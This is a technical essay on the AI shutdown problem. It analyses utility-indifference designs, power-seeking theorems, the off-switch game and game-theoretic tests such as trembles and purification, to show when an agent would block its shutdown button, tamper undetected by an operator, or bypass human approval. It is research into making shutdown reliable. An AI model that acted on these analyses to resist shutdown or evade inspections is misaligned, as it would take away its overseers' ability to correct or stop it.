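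In practice, trying to influence the shutdown button usually takes time or resources. Thornley's Third Theorem accounts for this and shows that any agent with a little patience will sometimes accept worse results now to influence the button later. More patient agents accept greater losses. Patience also makes agents more useful, so a designer can't rely on these losses to deter a useful agent from interfering.

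Thorstad objects that in the First Theorem, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it has found on a walk but still drop it when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request gives the agent new evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and a further reason to comply if it cares about what people want. The agent may then prefer to shut down.

This is a good reason to doubt that useful agents will generally resist requests, but it does not help a design that depends on indifference. Thorstad's agent is safe because it prefers to comply, and the theorem still describes how it acts on that preference.

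### What a structural tie costs

Agents with a compensation term escape the Second Theorem because, as Thornley notes, they violate Option Set Independence. The value they place on shutdown depends on what else they could achieve. For the agent that discovers facts, being shut down after 2 facts could tie with carrying on to 4 when it expects to reach 4, and with carrying on to 5 when it expects to reach 5.

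This kind of indifference conflicts with sensible betting. Suppose we measure all outcomes by one utility function and want an agent to meet two conditions:

- Ignoring the odds of a press: if one action gives more utility than another when a press occurs, and also when no press occurs, the agent prefers it, however the two actions affect the probability of a press.
- Betting sensibly: if two actions lead to the same probability of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

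Suppose the agent sets the probability of a press to either 0.9 or 0.1, then buys one betting ticket. A ticket pays 1 if its prediction comes true, but the ticket for the likelier result has a fee of 0.1.

| Action | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a press likely, bet on a press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Make a press likely, bet against a press | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
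| Make a press unlikely, bet against a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Make a press unlikely, bet on a press | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

An agent that meets both conditions prefers each action to the one below it and the bottom action to the top one, which makes its preferences circular. So an agent without circular preferences cannot meet both conditions in every situation.

The agent described by Soares and colleagues acts as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, so it will bet against a press at any odds. Some foolish bets seem acceptable if the losses stay within known limits, since people may not want an agent to arrange good results for itself after a press. But the compensation term doesn't set such limits, and the agent may be staking its owner's money.

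### Which way a broken tie falls

Now take a tie that errors can break, such as one that relies on a fixed payoff for shutdown. Give the agent one shutdown outcome and n ways of continuing, all worth 10 by design. Add an independent error to each, from the same continuous distribution, and let the agent choose whichever comes out highest. No outcome has an advantage over the others, so each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to come out on top. Shutdown therefore wins with probability

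1 / (n + 1)

The chance that the tie breaks toward stopping is 50% if there is one way of continuing, 10% if there are nine and 1% if there are 99. The size of the errors makes no difference, because only the errors separate options that are exactly tied. With nine ways of continuing, errors of a millionth give the same 10% as errors of 0.1.

The size of the errors affects how hard the agent will work to influence whether the button is pressed. With nine ways of continuing and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-looking option seems about 0.15 better than shutdown on average. Blocking the button is then worth about 0.07 to the agent if it lowers the probability of a press by 0.5.

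Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a related result about whole reward functions. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define "most" reward functions by taking one and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever one we start from, the claim is true for at least as many of the shuffled versions as its opposite is.

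Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 3, 1 and 0. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six ways to assign them. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore chooses shutdown in a third of the cases, which is 1/(n + 1) with n = 2 other states. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any given state of this kind, most reward functions lead such an agent to end up somewhere else. Since the agent can't leave shutdown to reach a better state, it has to avoid shutdown altogether. In one Pac-Man position, for example, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going elsewhere, so most reward functions favour going elsewhere.

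The result depends on the agent caring about later rewards, because an agent that cares only about its next reward gains nothing from having more options later. Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent chooses optimally in a finite world. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some reward functions more likely than others.

A design that relies on a tie is unusually exposed to this kind of argument, because the errors alone determine the agent's choice. Even someone who thinks an agent's goals are nothing like random could use the theory to describe its errors, as long as the errors are equally likely to favor any outcome.

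### When the errors are not random

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we learn little about an agent from what it would do if its values were shuffled. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 is unlikely to have had those values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more shuffled versions of the person's values that favour crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime.

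This is convincing when the values are far apart, but much less so near a tie. There, reversing the agent's preference might only mean valuing shutdown at 9.999 and continuing at 10.001 instead of the other way round, and training could easily produce either.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how we count outcomes. If we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave, then by the theorem of Turner and colleagues most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. This would be an easy fix if it worked on real agents, but if it failed because a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then counting states was already a poor guide to what agents favour.

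The same problem arises when errors aren't independent. If nine ways of continuing all share one error, they behave like a single outcome, and shutdown ranks highest half the time. If they fall into three groups, each with its own error, shutdown ranks highest 25% of the time. So n should be the number of errors that vary independently, which may be far smaller than the number of things the agent could do.

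Errors may also be biased in one direction. Training that rewards finished tasks could inflate the value of every way of continuing, while training on obedience to stop requests could inflate the value of shutdown. With nine ways of continuing and independent normal errors, shutdown has the highest value 10% of the time if there is no bias. If shutdown's error averages three standard deviations higher than the others, that rises to about 90%. The 1/(n + 1) formula is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the direction of the errors, but evidence of bias should quickly override it.

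In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that an agent's desires for different possible worlds are random and independent, with the same average and a symmetric distribution around it. In any one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts and normally distributed desires, it is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because a gamble's expected utility averages over many outcomes and so is seldom extremely high. Gallow adds that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

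This could favour shutdown when a tie breaks. Suppose shutdown has one certain result, and each of nine ways of continuing has four equally likely results of its own. If each result has an independent normal error, shutdown wins about 24% of the time instead of 10%. But Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that give the agent more choices later. This bias favours staying on if that lets the agent choose among the nine, but it is not a bias towards survival itself.

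Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents with random goals would seek to survive. With some idealisation, a surviving agent could produce the same result as its own destruction by doing nothing. Survival then adds options without removing any, so a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. This argument doesn't quite fit an agent with a compensation term, because the agent receives the compensation only after a press and can't get it by doing nothing.

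Most choices also involve trade-offs, and for these Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out any one and face equal chances of the other nine, or raise any one's probability to a quarter and leave the others at a twelfth each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and likes the rest equally will rule that one out, while an agent that likes only one outcome will make it more likely. We can't say which choice is more probable without knowing how the agent got its goals, and Tarsney does not argue that real agents' goals are random. The prediction is secure only when one option offers everything the other does and more.

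Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to extend the theory to trained agents. As Thorstad explains, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the situations it met during training. Some of these functions may favour shutdown in a new situation. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, a sufficiently patient agent will no longer favour shutdown. The swapped function fits the training data just as well, so by assumption it is equally likely. Each additional state of this kind makes shutdown less probable.

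Thorstad rejects the assumption because models apply what they have learned to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also cites Alexander Turner, lead author on the original theorems, who has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Results about optimal policies may therefore not apply to trained ones.

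Both points weaken the prediction that trained agents will avoid shutdown, but they give less support to the idea that training can produce an exact tie. A model could learn from thousands of examples that shutdown and continuing are about equally good and still value one slightly more. If the difference were too small to affect its behaviour in training, training would not correct it.

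## Testing the design against small mistakes in action

Even if an agent's utilities are exactly right, the agent and the people operating its shutdown button can still make mistakes carrying out their decisions. Game theorists call a small probability of such a mistake a tremble. They test whether a plan still makes sense when everyone might tremble, and a designer can test a shutdown mechanism the same way. This test can reveal one kind of tie, but not the kind that utility indifference creates.

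### Trembling-hand perfection

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, describe a simple game that illustrates the idea. Two players each choose L or R without knowing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Second player chooses L | Second player chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses L | 1 | 0 |
| First player chooses R | 0 | 0 |

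A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Both players choosing L is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing R, because a player gets 0 either way if the other chooses R. But L weakly dominates R, meaning it never does worse and sometimes does better. If there is any chance that the other player will choose L by mistake, L is the better choice, so trembles eliminate the equilibrium in which both choose R.

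Selten (1975) turned this idea into a definition in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, to rule out equilibria that depend on irrational behaviour in parts of a game that play never reaches. In the definition, each player has a small probability of taking every available action by mistake. These mistakes are called trembles. A set of strategies is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if, for some trembles that shrink towards zero, each player's strategy remains a best response to the others' strategies and trembles.

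A player who strictly prefers their strategy to every alternative will still prefer it if the trembles are small enough. As Wolitzky (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Equilibrium Refinements*, the definition therefore excludes an equilibrium only when somebody faces a tie. It can also be too lenient, because it requires only that some trembles support the strategy. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a player gets 2 from either L or R if the other player chooses U, as they should. L is better if the other player is more likely to slip to M than to D, and R is better if D is the more likely slip, so both pass. A designer should also check the mistakes that people are likely to make.

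Two related definitions use trembles differently. Proper equilibrium requires mistakes that lose a player more payoff to be far less likely than mistakes that lose less, with the ratio of their probabilities shrinking to zero. Sequential equilibrium uses trembles only to work out what players should believe after an unexpected move, and does not require their strategies to be best responses while the trembles last. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, report that perfect and sequential equilibrium coincide in generic games. The choice between them matters when payoffs tie, and an indifference design is built to make them tie.

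### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without necessarily knowing what that utility is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing its plan and waiting for the human, who either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

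Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U. Deferring is worth the average of π(U) × U over everything the robot thinks U might be. If the robot doesn't ask, the best it can expect is E(U) from acting or 0 from switching itself off, whichever is higher. So

value of deferring = E( π(U) × U ) − max( E(U), 0 )

A rational human lets the robot go ahead whenever U is at least 0 and otherwise stops it. If the robot is certain that U is 10, it expects the human to approve, so waiting is worth 10, the same as acting at once. If it is certain that U is −10, it expects the human to stop it, so waiting is worth 0, the same as switching itself off. So when the robot is certain of U, deferring to the human is worth exactly as much as its best alternative.

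The table gives the payoffs when the robot is certain that U is 10.

| | Human would allow the action | Human would stop the action |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts at once | 10 | 10 |
| Robot waits | 10 | 0 |

Acting weakly dominates waiting, just as L weakly dominates R. If the human wrongly stops the robot with probability e, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e) and acting is worth 10, so the robot acts without asking for any e above zero. A robot that is certain its action is harmful switches itself off instead of asking, because a careless human might approve the action.

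Exact indifference still breaks if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human whose mistakes become rarer in roughly this way, at a rate set by a parameter β. If β is 1, the human wrongly stops an action worth 10 only about once in 22,000 times. For a robot that is certain of the action's value, waiting then lowers the expected payoff by less than 0.0005, which is still enough to break the tie between waiting and acting.

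Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connect this with the work of Soares and colleagues. If pressing the off switch is as unrelated to the quality of the robot's action as a lightning strike, deferring can tie with the robot's best alternative but never beat it. Deferring is strictly better only if the robot learns something from the human's decision.

### How uncertainty creates a margin

Now suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected utility of 8 − 2 = 6. Deferring to a perfect human is worth 8, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. If the human instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, then

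value of waiting = 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 10 = 8 − 10e

This is more than 6 as long as e is below 20%, so the robot strictly prefers to defer, even if the human makes a fair number of mistakes.

More generally, let p be the probability that the action is good, g its average value if it is good, and b the average loss if it is bad. A robot that would otherwise act defers if

e < (1 − p) × b / ( p × g + (1 − p) × b )

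When g and b are equal, the limit is 1 − p, the robot's chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure will tolerate an error rate of up to 1%, and one that is 99.9% sure only 0.1%. At the limit, the robot would consider an order to stop as likely to be mistaken as correct.

The limit also depends on what the robot could lose. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she wants the hotel. The average loss if she doesn't is only 5, and the average gain if she does is 45. Rob stops asking Alice once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. If the range were −40 to 60, the formula would give a limit of about 31%.

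Error rates above 1% seem easy to reach. Rob might mishear Alice, and Neth adds that people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves. A machine can also be right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Neth replies that this reasoning is only as good as the robot's prior beliefs. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, but they now have to give the robot sensible beliefs about those preferences, which may be equally hard.

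Neth also distinguishes deferring, where the robot is bound by the answer, from listening, where it can still do as it likes. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would lose nothing by listening to Alice, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Testers therefore can't assume that an agent willing to ask permission will accept a refusal.

The robot can also make mistakes in its own reasoning. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good implies that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, but it assumes that the agent is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that exact updating is computationally intractable, so real systems can at best approximate it. Any chance of updating wrongly makes it rational for the robot to refuse free information in some situations.

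Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. They find that five numbers determine what the robot does: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. (One term of their main theorem has a misprint, which the proof corrects.)

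In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, suppose the human stops a good action with probability s and allows a bad one with probability t. Waiting is then worth 8 × (1 − s) − 2t, so the robot defers if 8s + 2t is less than 2. An overcautious supervisor could therefore lose control sooner than a lax one, because wrongly stopping the robot discourages deference four times as much as wrongly approving. The robot will defer even to someone who approves almost everything, provided they never stop a good action. If the human never approves a bad action, the robot will still stop deferring once they block more than a quarter of its good ones.

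Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

value of deferring = σ² × E(π′) − |μ| × P(human overrules the robot)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to approve as U rises. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, which disappears as the robot's uncertainty goes to zero. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled its best guess at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion in a model where the robot learns from a human's signals. In that model, if the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain.

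A designer might try to widen the margin by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. Their model is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, use those sources to learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

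### When the human sees less than the robot

Deference can also fail when nobody makes mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In one of their examples, an AI has some code that should delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows whether the code is of a legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

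| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the user does best to stop it on version 1.0 and let it go ahead on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Garber and colleagues find that no other plan does as well. The AI therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though both are rational and want the same thing. Since the AI strictly prefers this plan to always waiting, adding trembles (small random mistakes in action) will not restore deference.

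Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's observations already contain everything relevant in the AI's, there is an optimal plan in which the AI always waits. If the AI's observations contain everything relevant in the human's, there is an optimal plan in which it never waits. They also construct cases in which giving the human more information makes the AI defer less.

These results assume that there is no penalty for asking. In the earlier example, deferring to a perfect human is worth 2 more than acting, so the robot will ask if the penalty is less than 2. A robot that is certain of its action won't ask if there is any penalty, however small.

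### Ties that trembles cannot break

In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain what the human wants is indifferent between acting and waiting only if the human makes no mistakes. The compensation term creates a different kind of indifference. In the running example with free tampering, the agent's payoff is 10 whichever action it takes and whether or not the button is pressed.

Trembles can only change how likely each outcome is, and because both outcomes are worth 10, any weighted average of them is also 10. Leaving the button alone is therefore a best response to every possible tremble, so it passes a much stricter test than Selten's. But blocking the button passes too, and so does pressing it. The test reveals no problem with the design, even though an error of −0.1 in the compensation is enough to make the agent block the button.

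Payoff errors can break exact indifference because they introduce new numbers, while trembles only mix the payoffs that are already there. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, note that trembles correspond to a much smaller class of changes than payoff perturbations do. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate the difference in a proof that turns a given equilibrium into one where every player has a strict preference. With two or more players, they can do this through each player's doubts about the others, but with a single player they have to add a small bonus to the payoffs. An agent with a compensation term is much like that single player, because its payoff doesn't depend on what the human does.

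Fudenberg and colleagues are mainly concerned that game theorists may reject equilibria too quickly. If an equilibrium fails a test in one game but passes it in games with almost identical payoffs, an analyst who is unsure of the payoffs should hesitate to rule it out. In their game with L and R, trembles eliminate the equilibrium in which both players choose R. If the payoff from that outcome were 0.01 instead of 0, a player who expected the other to choose R would strictly prefer R, and small enough trembles would no longer eliminate the equilibrium. They prove that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can make any Nash equilibrium without randomisation strict in this way.

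The same applies to the robot that is certain its action is worth 10. If it receives a bonus of 0.1 for waiting, it defers as long as the human wrongly stops it less than 1% of the time. If it instead receives a penalty of 0.1, it won't defer even to a human who never makes mistakes. A designer who knows the payoffs only to within 0.1 can't tell from the tremble test which of these two robots they have.

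Fudenberg and colleagues also let players be slightly unsure which game they are playing. There is a small probability that the payoffs are very different, and some players may know more about this than others. (Purification, by contrast, uses payoff differences that are small but always present.) An unexpected move may then be a sign that the player who made it knows something about the payoffs, so a rational player who sees it may change course.

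The same question arises when a human orders a robot to stop. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its action is worth 10, with a 1% chance that the action is worth −10. If the human is wrong once in 1,000 times, an order to stop raises the robot's estimate of the probability that the action is harmful from 1% to about 91%. If the human is wrong once in 100 times, the estimate rises only to 50%. The robot's doubt and the human's error rate are small in both cases, but the robot defers only if its doubt is larger than the error rate. A designer who wants a nearly certain robot to defer therefore has to compare the two, and can't treat either as negligible.

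### Trembles and the undefined compensation

Trembles do solve one problem for the indifference method, the division by zero that Armstrong warned about. The compensation term uses the expected value of the task without a press, which is undefined when a press is certain, and the expected value of U_S after a press, which is undefined when a press is impossible.

If every action leaves some chance of each outcome, both values in the compensation term are well defined. Suppose the agent presses the button, but there is a 0.1% chance that the press fails to register. The agent can then calculate what the task would be worth if the press failed. If that value is 10 and shutdown is worth 2 before compensation, the compensation term is 8, and pressing the button is worth 0.999 × (2 + 8) + 0.001 × 10 = 10. Sequential equilibrium similarly uses trembles, or small chances of error, to give players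 definite beliefs about events that would otherwise have zero probability.

However, the answer depends on why the press might fail. Suppose the button stops working only when the programmers have already approved a more valuable version of the task, worth 12. The compensation term then rises to 10, so the agent expects 12 from pressing the button and only 10 from leaving it alone. To avoid this, failures must be unrelated to anything else that affects the value of the task. This is one attraction of Armstrong's suggestion to use a quantum measurement, which also keeps the probability constant.

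A learning agent also gets little data about rare failures. If it presses the button 10,000 times in training and 0.1% of the presses fail, it sees what happens after a failure only about ten times. If the value of the task typically varies by 1 between attempts, the agent's estimate of the average from those ten failures will typically be off by about 0.3. When the estimate is too high, the agent will prefer pressing the button to leaving it alone.

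## Testing the design against private payoff noise

The remaining perturbation is private noise, the small bonuses and penalties that each copy of an agent attaches to its actions and that nobody else can see. Game theorists often use such noise to defend behaviour that rests on exact indifference. The economist John Harsanyi's purification theorem, proved in 1973, shows that such behaviour can survive small private shocks to everyone's payoffs. The theorem works because other players' incentives hold each player's behaviour in place. Nothing does this for an agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button, so the result does not carry over to utility indifference.

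### An inspection game

Suppose an agent can tamper with its shutdown button or leave it alone, and its operator can inspect the button or not. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. Leaving the button alone is worth 0 to the agent. Tampering is worth 1 if the operator doesn't inspect and −3 if the operator catches it. Inspecting lowers the operator's payoff by 1, and catching the agent raises it by 4. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the operator's second.

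| | Operator inspects | Operator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tampers | −3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Agent leaves the button alone | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the operator always inspects, the agent leaves the button alone, which makes the inspections a waste of money. If the operator never inspects, the agent tampers, which makes inspections worthwhile. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, meaning that the players choose at random with particular probabilities. Let p be the probability of tampering and q the probability of an inspection. Then

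agent's gain from tampering = (1 − q) × 1 − q × 3 = 1 − 4q

operator's gain from inspecting = 4p − 1

Each player is willing to randomise only if their own gain is zero, so p and q are both 1/4.

One common complaint about equilibria like this is that people rarely seem to roll dice before they act. Another is that an indifferent agent has no reason of its own to tamper exactly a quarter of the time, because the operator's payoffs determine that figure. Pei (2023) remarks in *Lecture 14*, a set of slides that covers purification, that this logic "sounds weird".

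Harsanyi's answer was that a table of payoffs is only an approximation. Suppose tampering is worth an extra amount η to the agent, which is equally likely to be anything between −s and s, and only the agent knows η. It tampers when η is greater than 4q − 1. The agent no longer randomises, because it is almost never indifferent. But the operator can't see η and so still faces an agent that tampers with some probability:

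P(tampering) = ( s − (4q − 1) ) / 2s

The operator is willing to inspect only some of the time if this probability is exactly 1/4. Solving for q gives

q = 1/4 + s/8

If s is 0.1, the operator inspects 26.25% of the time, and the agent tampers when η is above 0.05, which happens a quarter of the time. The noise raises the inspection rate slightly but doesn't change the tampering rate.

The operator still randomises in this version, but no longer needs to if a second private shock affects the value of an inspection. If both shocks lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the agent tampers when its shock is above about 0.052, and the operator inspects when theirs is above about 0.047. An outside observer would see tampering 23.8% of the time and inspections 26.3% of the time. With shocks a tenth as large, the figures are 24.9% and 25.1%.

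### What the theorem requires

The theorem concerns games in which a finite number of players each choose once, at the same time, from a finite list of actions. Each player receives private shocks to their payoffs, and the shocks shrink towards zero. The theorem has two parts:

- Purity: in the game with shocks, each player almost always has a single best action, so nobody needs to randomise.
- Approachability: for any regular equilibrium of the original game, and any way of shrinking the shocks, the games with shocks have equilibria in which the frequency of each action approaches its original probability.

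The shocks must be independent across players and come from continuous distributions, so that no single value has a positive probability. If the players' shocks are strongly correlated, even very small ones can eliminate all but one of a game's equilibria.

Players use pure strategies because, given what the other players do, the shocks that would give two actions exactly the same payoff have zero probability.

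The equilibrium must be regular to be approachable. In Pei's definition, we first choose a reference action for each player. For every other action, we multiply its probability by the difference between its payoff and the reference action's payoff. In equilibrium these products are zero, and each player's probabilities add up to 1. The equilibrium is regular if, for some choice of reference actions, the matrix of derivatives of these equations is invertible. A small change to the equations then moves the solution only slightly.

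In the inspection game, the shocks change the agent's condition from 1 − 4q = 0 to 1 − 4q + s/2 = 0. A small rise in q offsets the extra term because the agent's gain from tampering depends on q. If that gain did not depend on the operator's behaviour, no inspection rate could offset the extra term.

In games of this kind with generic payoffs, every equilibrium is regular. But the theorem establishes only that a nearby equilibrium exists, not that players will reach it. Ellison and Fudenberg (1998), in *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria*, model a large population whose members have slightly different payoffs and learn from one another's behaviour. They find that whether a mixed equilibrium is stable often depends on how those differences are distributed. So an operator and an agent that adapt to each other may not settle at the mixture the theorem describes.

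### What happens when nobody adjusts

Suppose the operator can't adjust the inspection rate, perhaps because a written policy fixes it at 25%. The agent's gain from tampering is then zero before the shock is added, so it tampers whenever the shock is positive. The table compares this case with one where the operator responds to the agent.

| Range of the agent's shock | Inspection rate if the operator adjusts | Tampering rate if the operator adjusts | Tampering rate if inspections stay at 25% |
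|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 26.25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 28.75% | 25% | 100% |
| −0.2 to 0 | 23.75% | 25% | 0% |

When the operator adjusts, even shocks that always favour tampering only lead to more inspections. Pei's own example is similar. Two players want to meet, but each prefers a different place. If they meet, the player who prefers that place gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they miss each other, both get 0. In the mixed equilibrium without noise, each goes to their own preferred place two thirds of the time. Pei then gives both players a random, non-negative bonus for going to the first player's preferred place. If the bonus is at most 0.1, the first player still goes there about 65% of the time, and the second goes to their own preferred place about 67% of the time.

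When inspections stay at 25%, nothing offsets the noise, so shrinking it does not help. Shocks between 0 and 0.000002 still produce tampering 100% of the time. The noise may also be the same for every copy of an agent, since copies of a trained model share the same weights. The 50% in the first row would then mean that half of all training runs produce a model that always tampers and half produce one that never does.

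A fixed inspection rate is a problem here only because it is set at the level that makes the agent indifferent. At 27.5%, tampering lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.1 before its shock, so no shock between −0.1 and 0.1 makes tampering worthwhile. If the 4 represents harm that an inspection prevents, the fixed 27.5% rate also reduces the operator's average loss per round from 1 in the original equilibrium to 0.275. The operator has to commit to this rate, however, because once tampering stops, each inspection looks like a waste.

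An agent with a compensation term resembles the agent that faces a fixed 25% rate. The term makes its payoff independent of the probability of a press, so the operator can't use the button to offset a shock. Its equilibrium isn't regular either. When tampering is free, blocking the button has no advantage over leaving it alone, whatever anyone does, so the derivatives for that action are all zero and the matrix is not invertible.

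In the running example, all three actions are worth 10. If each copy draws its three shocks independently from the same distribution, about a third of the copies leave the button alone, a third block it and a third press it. If the three shocks have different distributions, the proportions can differ. Suppose an agent is choosing only between leaving the button alone and blocking it, and the noise added to the advantage of blocking is uniformly distributed between −0.0005 and 0.0015. The agent will block the button 75% of the time, and making the noise a thousand times smaller would not change that figure.

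Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, discuss a similar case, in which a player has two actions with identical consequences. They call behaviour weakly purifiable if it is the limit of equilibrium behaviour for at least one sequence of shrinking shocks, and Harsanyi purifiable if it is the limit for every such sequence. A choice between duplicate actions is only weakly purifiable because different sequences lead to different limits. The same is therefore true of leaving the button alone, blocking it, pressing it or any mixture of the three.

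### When behaviour depends on history

Agents and operators usually deal with each other more than once, so the agent's behaviour could depend on what has already happened. The main result of Bhaskar and colleagues concerns behaviour that depends on history that no longer affects anyone's payoffs. They call an equilibrium Markov if each player's action depends only on the current state of the game and not on such history. They prove that only Markov equilibria are purifiable, even by the weak standard, under these conditions:

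- Only one player moves at a time.
- At most one player can observe the distant past.
- Everyone who is active sees the same signals, and each signal depends only on the latest action.
- The shocks are independent across players and over time.

The example is a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in each period. If the competitor stays out, both earn 1. If it enters, the store can accommodate it or fight. Accommodating gives the competitor 2 and the store 0, while fighting gives the competitor 0 and costs the store c. The store cares about future periods, discounted by a factor δ per period, and remembers everything. Each competitor sees only what happened in the previous period.

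In one equilibrium, the store would fight half of all entrants, whatever had happened before, so entering and staying out are both worth 1 to a competitor. Competitors stay out unless the store accommodated somebody in the previous period, so nobody ever enters. After an accommodation, they would enter with probability c / (δ(1 + c)), which makes fighting and accommodating equally good for the store. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, this probability is about 56%.

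In this test, each competitor gets a small private bonus for staying out and the store gets a small private bonus for fighting, with new draws in every period. When the store decides whether to fight, the next competitor will see that decision but nothing earlier. Earlier events therefore don't affect what the store can gain, and its bonus almost always leaves it with one best action, so it ignores them. A competitor therefore expects the same response from the store whatever happened in the previous period. It also almost always has one best action, so it ignores the previous period too. Since accommodating an entrant doesn't affect later entry, the store accommodates every entrant, and every competitor enters.

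Like the tampering rate in the inspection game, the competitors' 56% entry probability was determined by another player's incentives. The 56% entry probability fails because the equilibrium requires competitors to enter with probability 0 after some histories and 56% after others, even though their advantage from entering is the same in both cases. With the same distribution of shocks, the same advantage always produces the same probability of entry.

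Pei sketches a proof of an earlier result in this line, about a chain of generations. Each person is born with some goods, can give part of them to the previous generation and may receive a gift from the next. If everyone can see all past gifts, people can sustain giving by refusing to support anyone after somebody has failed to give. If they see only the previous gift, giving can still survive in a mixed equilibrium in which people who saw no gift are indifferent between giving and keeping. But once each person has a small independent shock, nobody gives in any equilibrium. A person prefers one action, a, to another, b, when

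shock to a − shock to b > payoff from b − payoff from a

If the next generation can't see back to what the previous generation did, the right-hand side is the same whatever that was, and so is the probability of each action. Working backwards through the chain shows that nobody's gift affects what anyone else does, so nobody has a reason to give.

Random behaviour alone does not make a design fail this test. Bhaskar and colleagues show that, for almost all payoffs, stationary Markov equilibria are Harsanyi purifiable in a broad class of these games, including those equilibria that involve mixing.

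### Obedience as a tie-break

Bhaskar and colleagues' argument suggests a problem for any agent that obeys an instruction only because it is indifferent, though they do not discuss AI. Suppose the agent in the running example can block or press its button without losing any payoff, and its operator tells it to leave the button alone. Blocking the button, pressing it and leaving it alone are each worth 10 to the agent, both before and after the instruction. The designer has added a rule that the agent should do what the operator asked if several options are equally good.

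Without noise, this agent always obeys. With private noise, its options are almost never exactly equal, so the rule almost never applies. If the three shocks have the same distribution and the instruction doesn't affect them, the instruction has no influence on the agent, however small the noise is. The agent leaves the button alone a third of the time whether or not the operator gives the instruction.

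In the design by Soares and colleagues, the agent strictly prefers to shut down after a press, because U_S then ranks shutdown above every alternative, so this does not apply to that choice. The risk applies to requests the operator might make before the press, such as to leave the button alone, report a fault in it or repair it.

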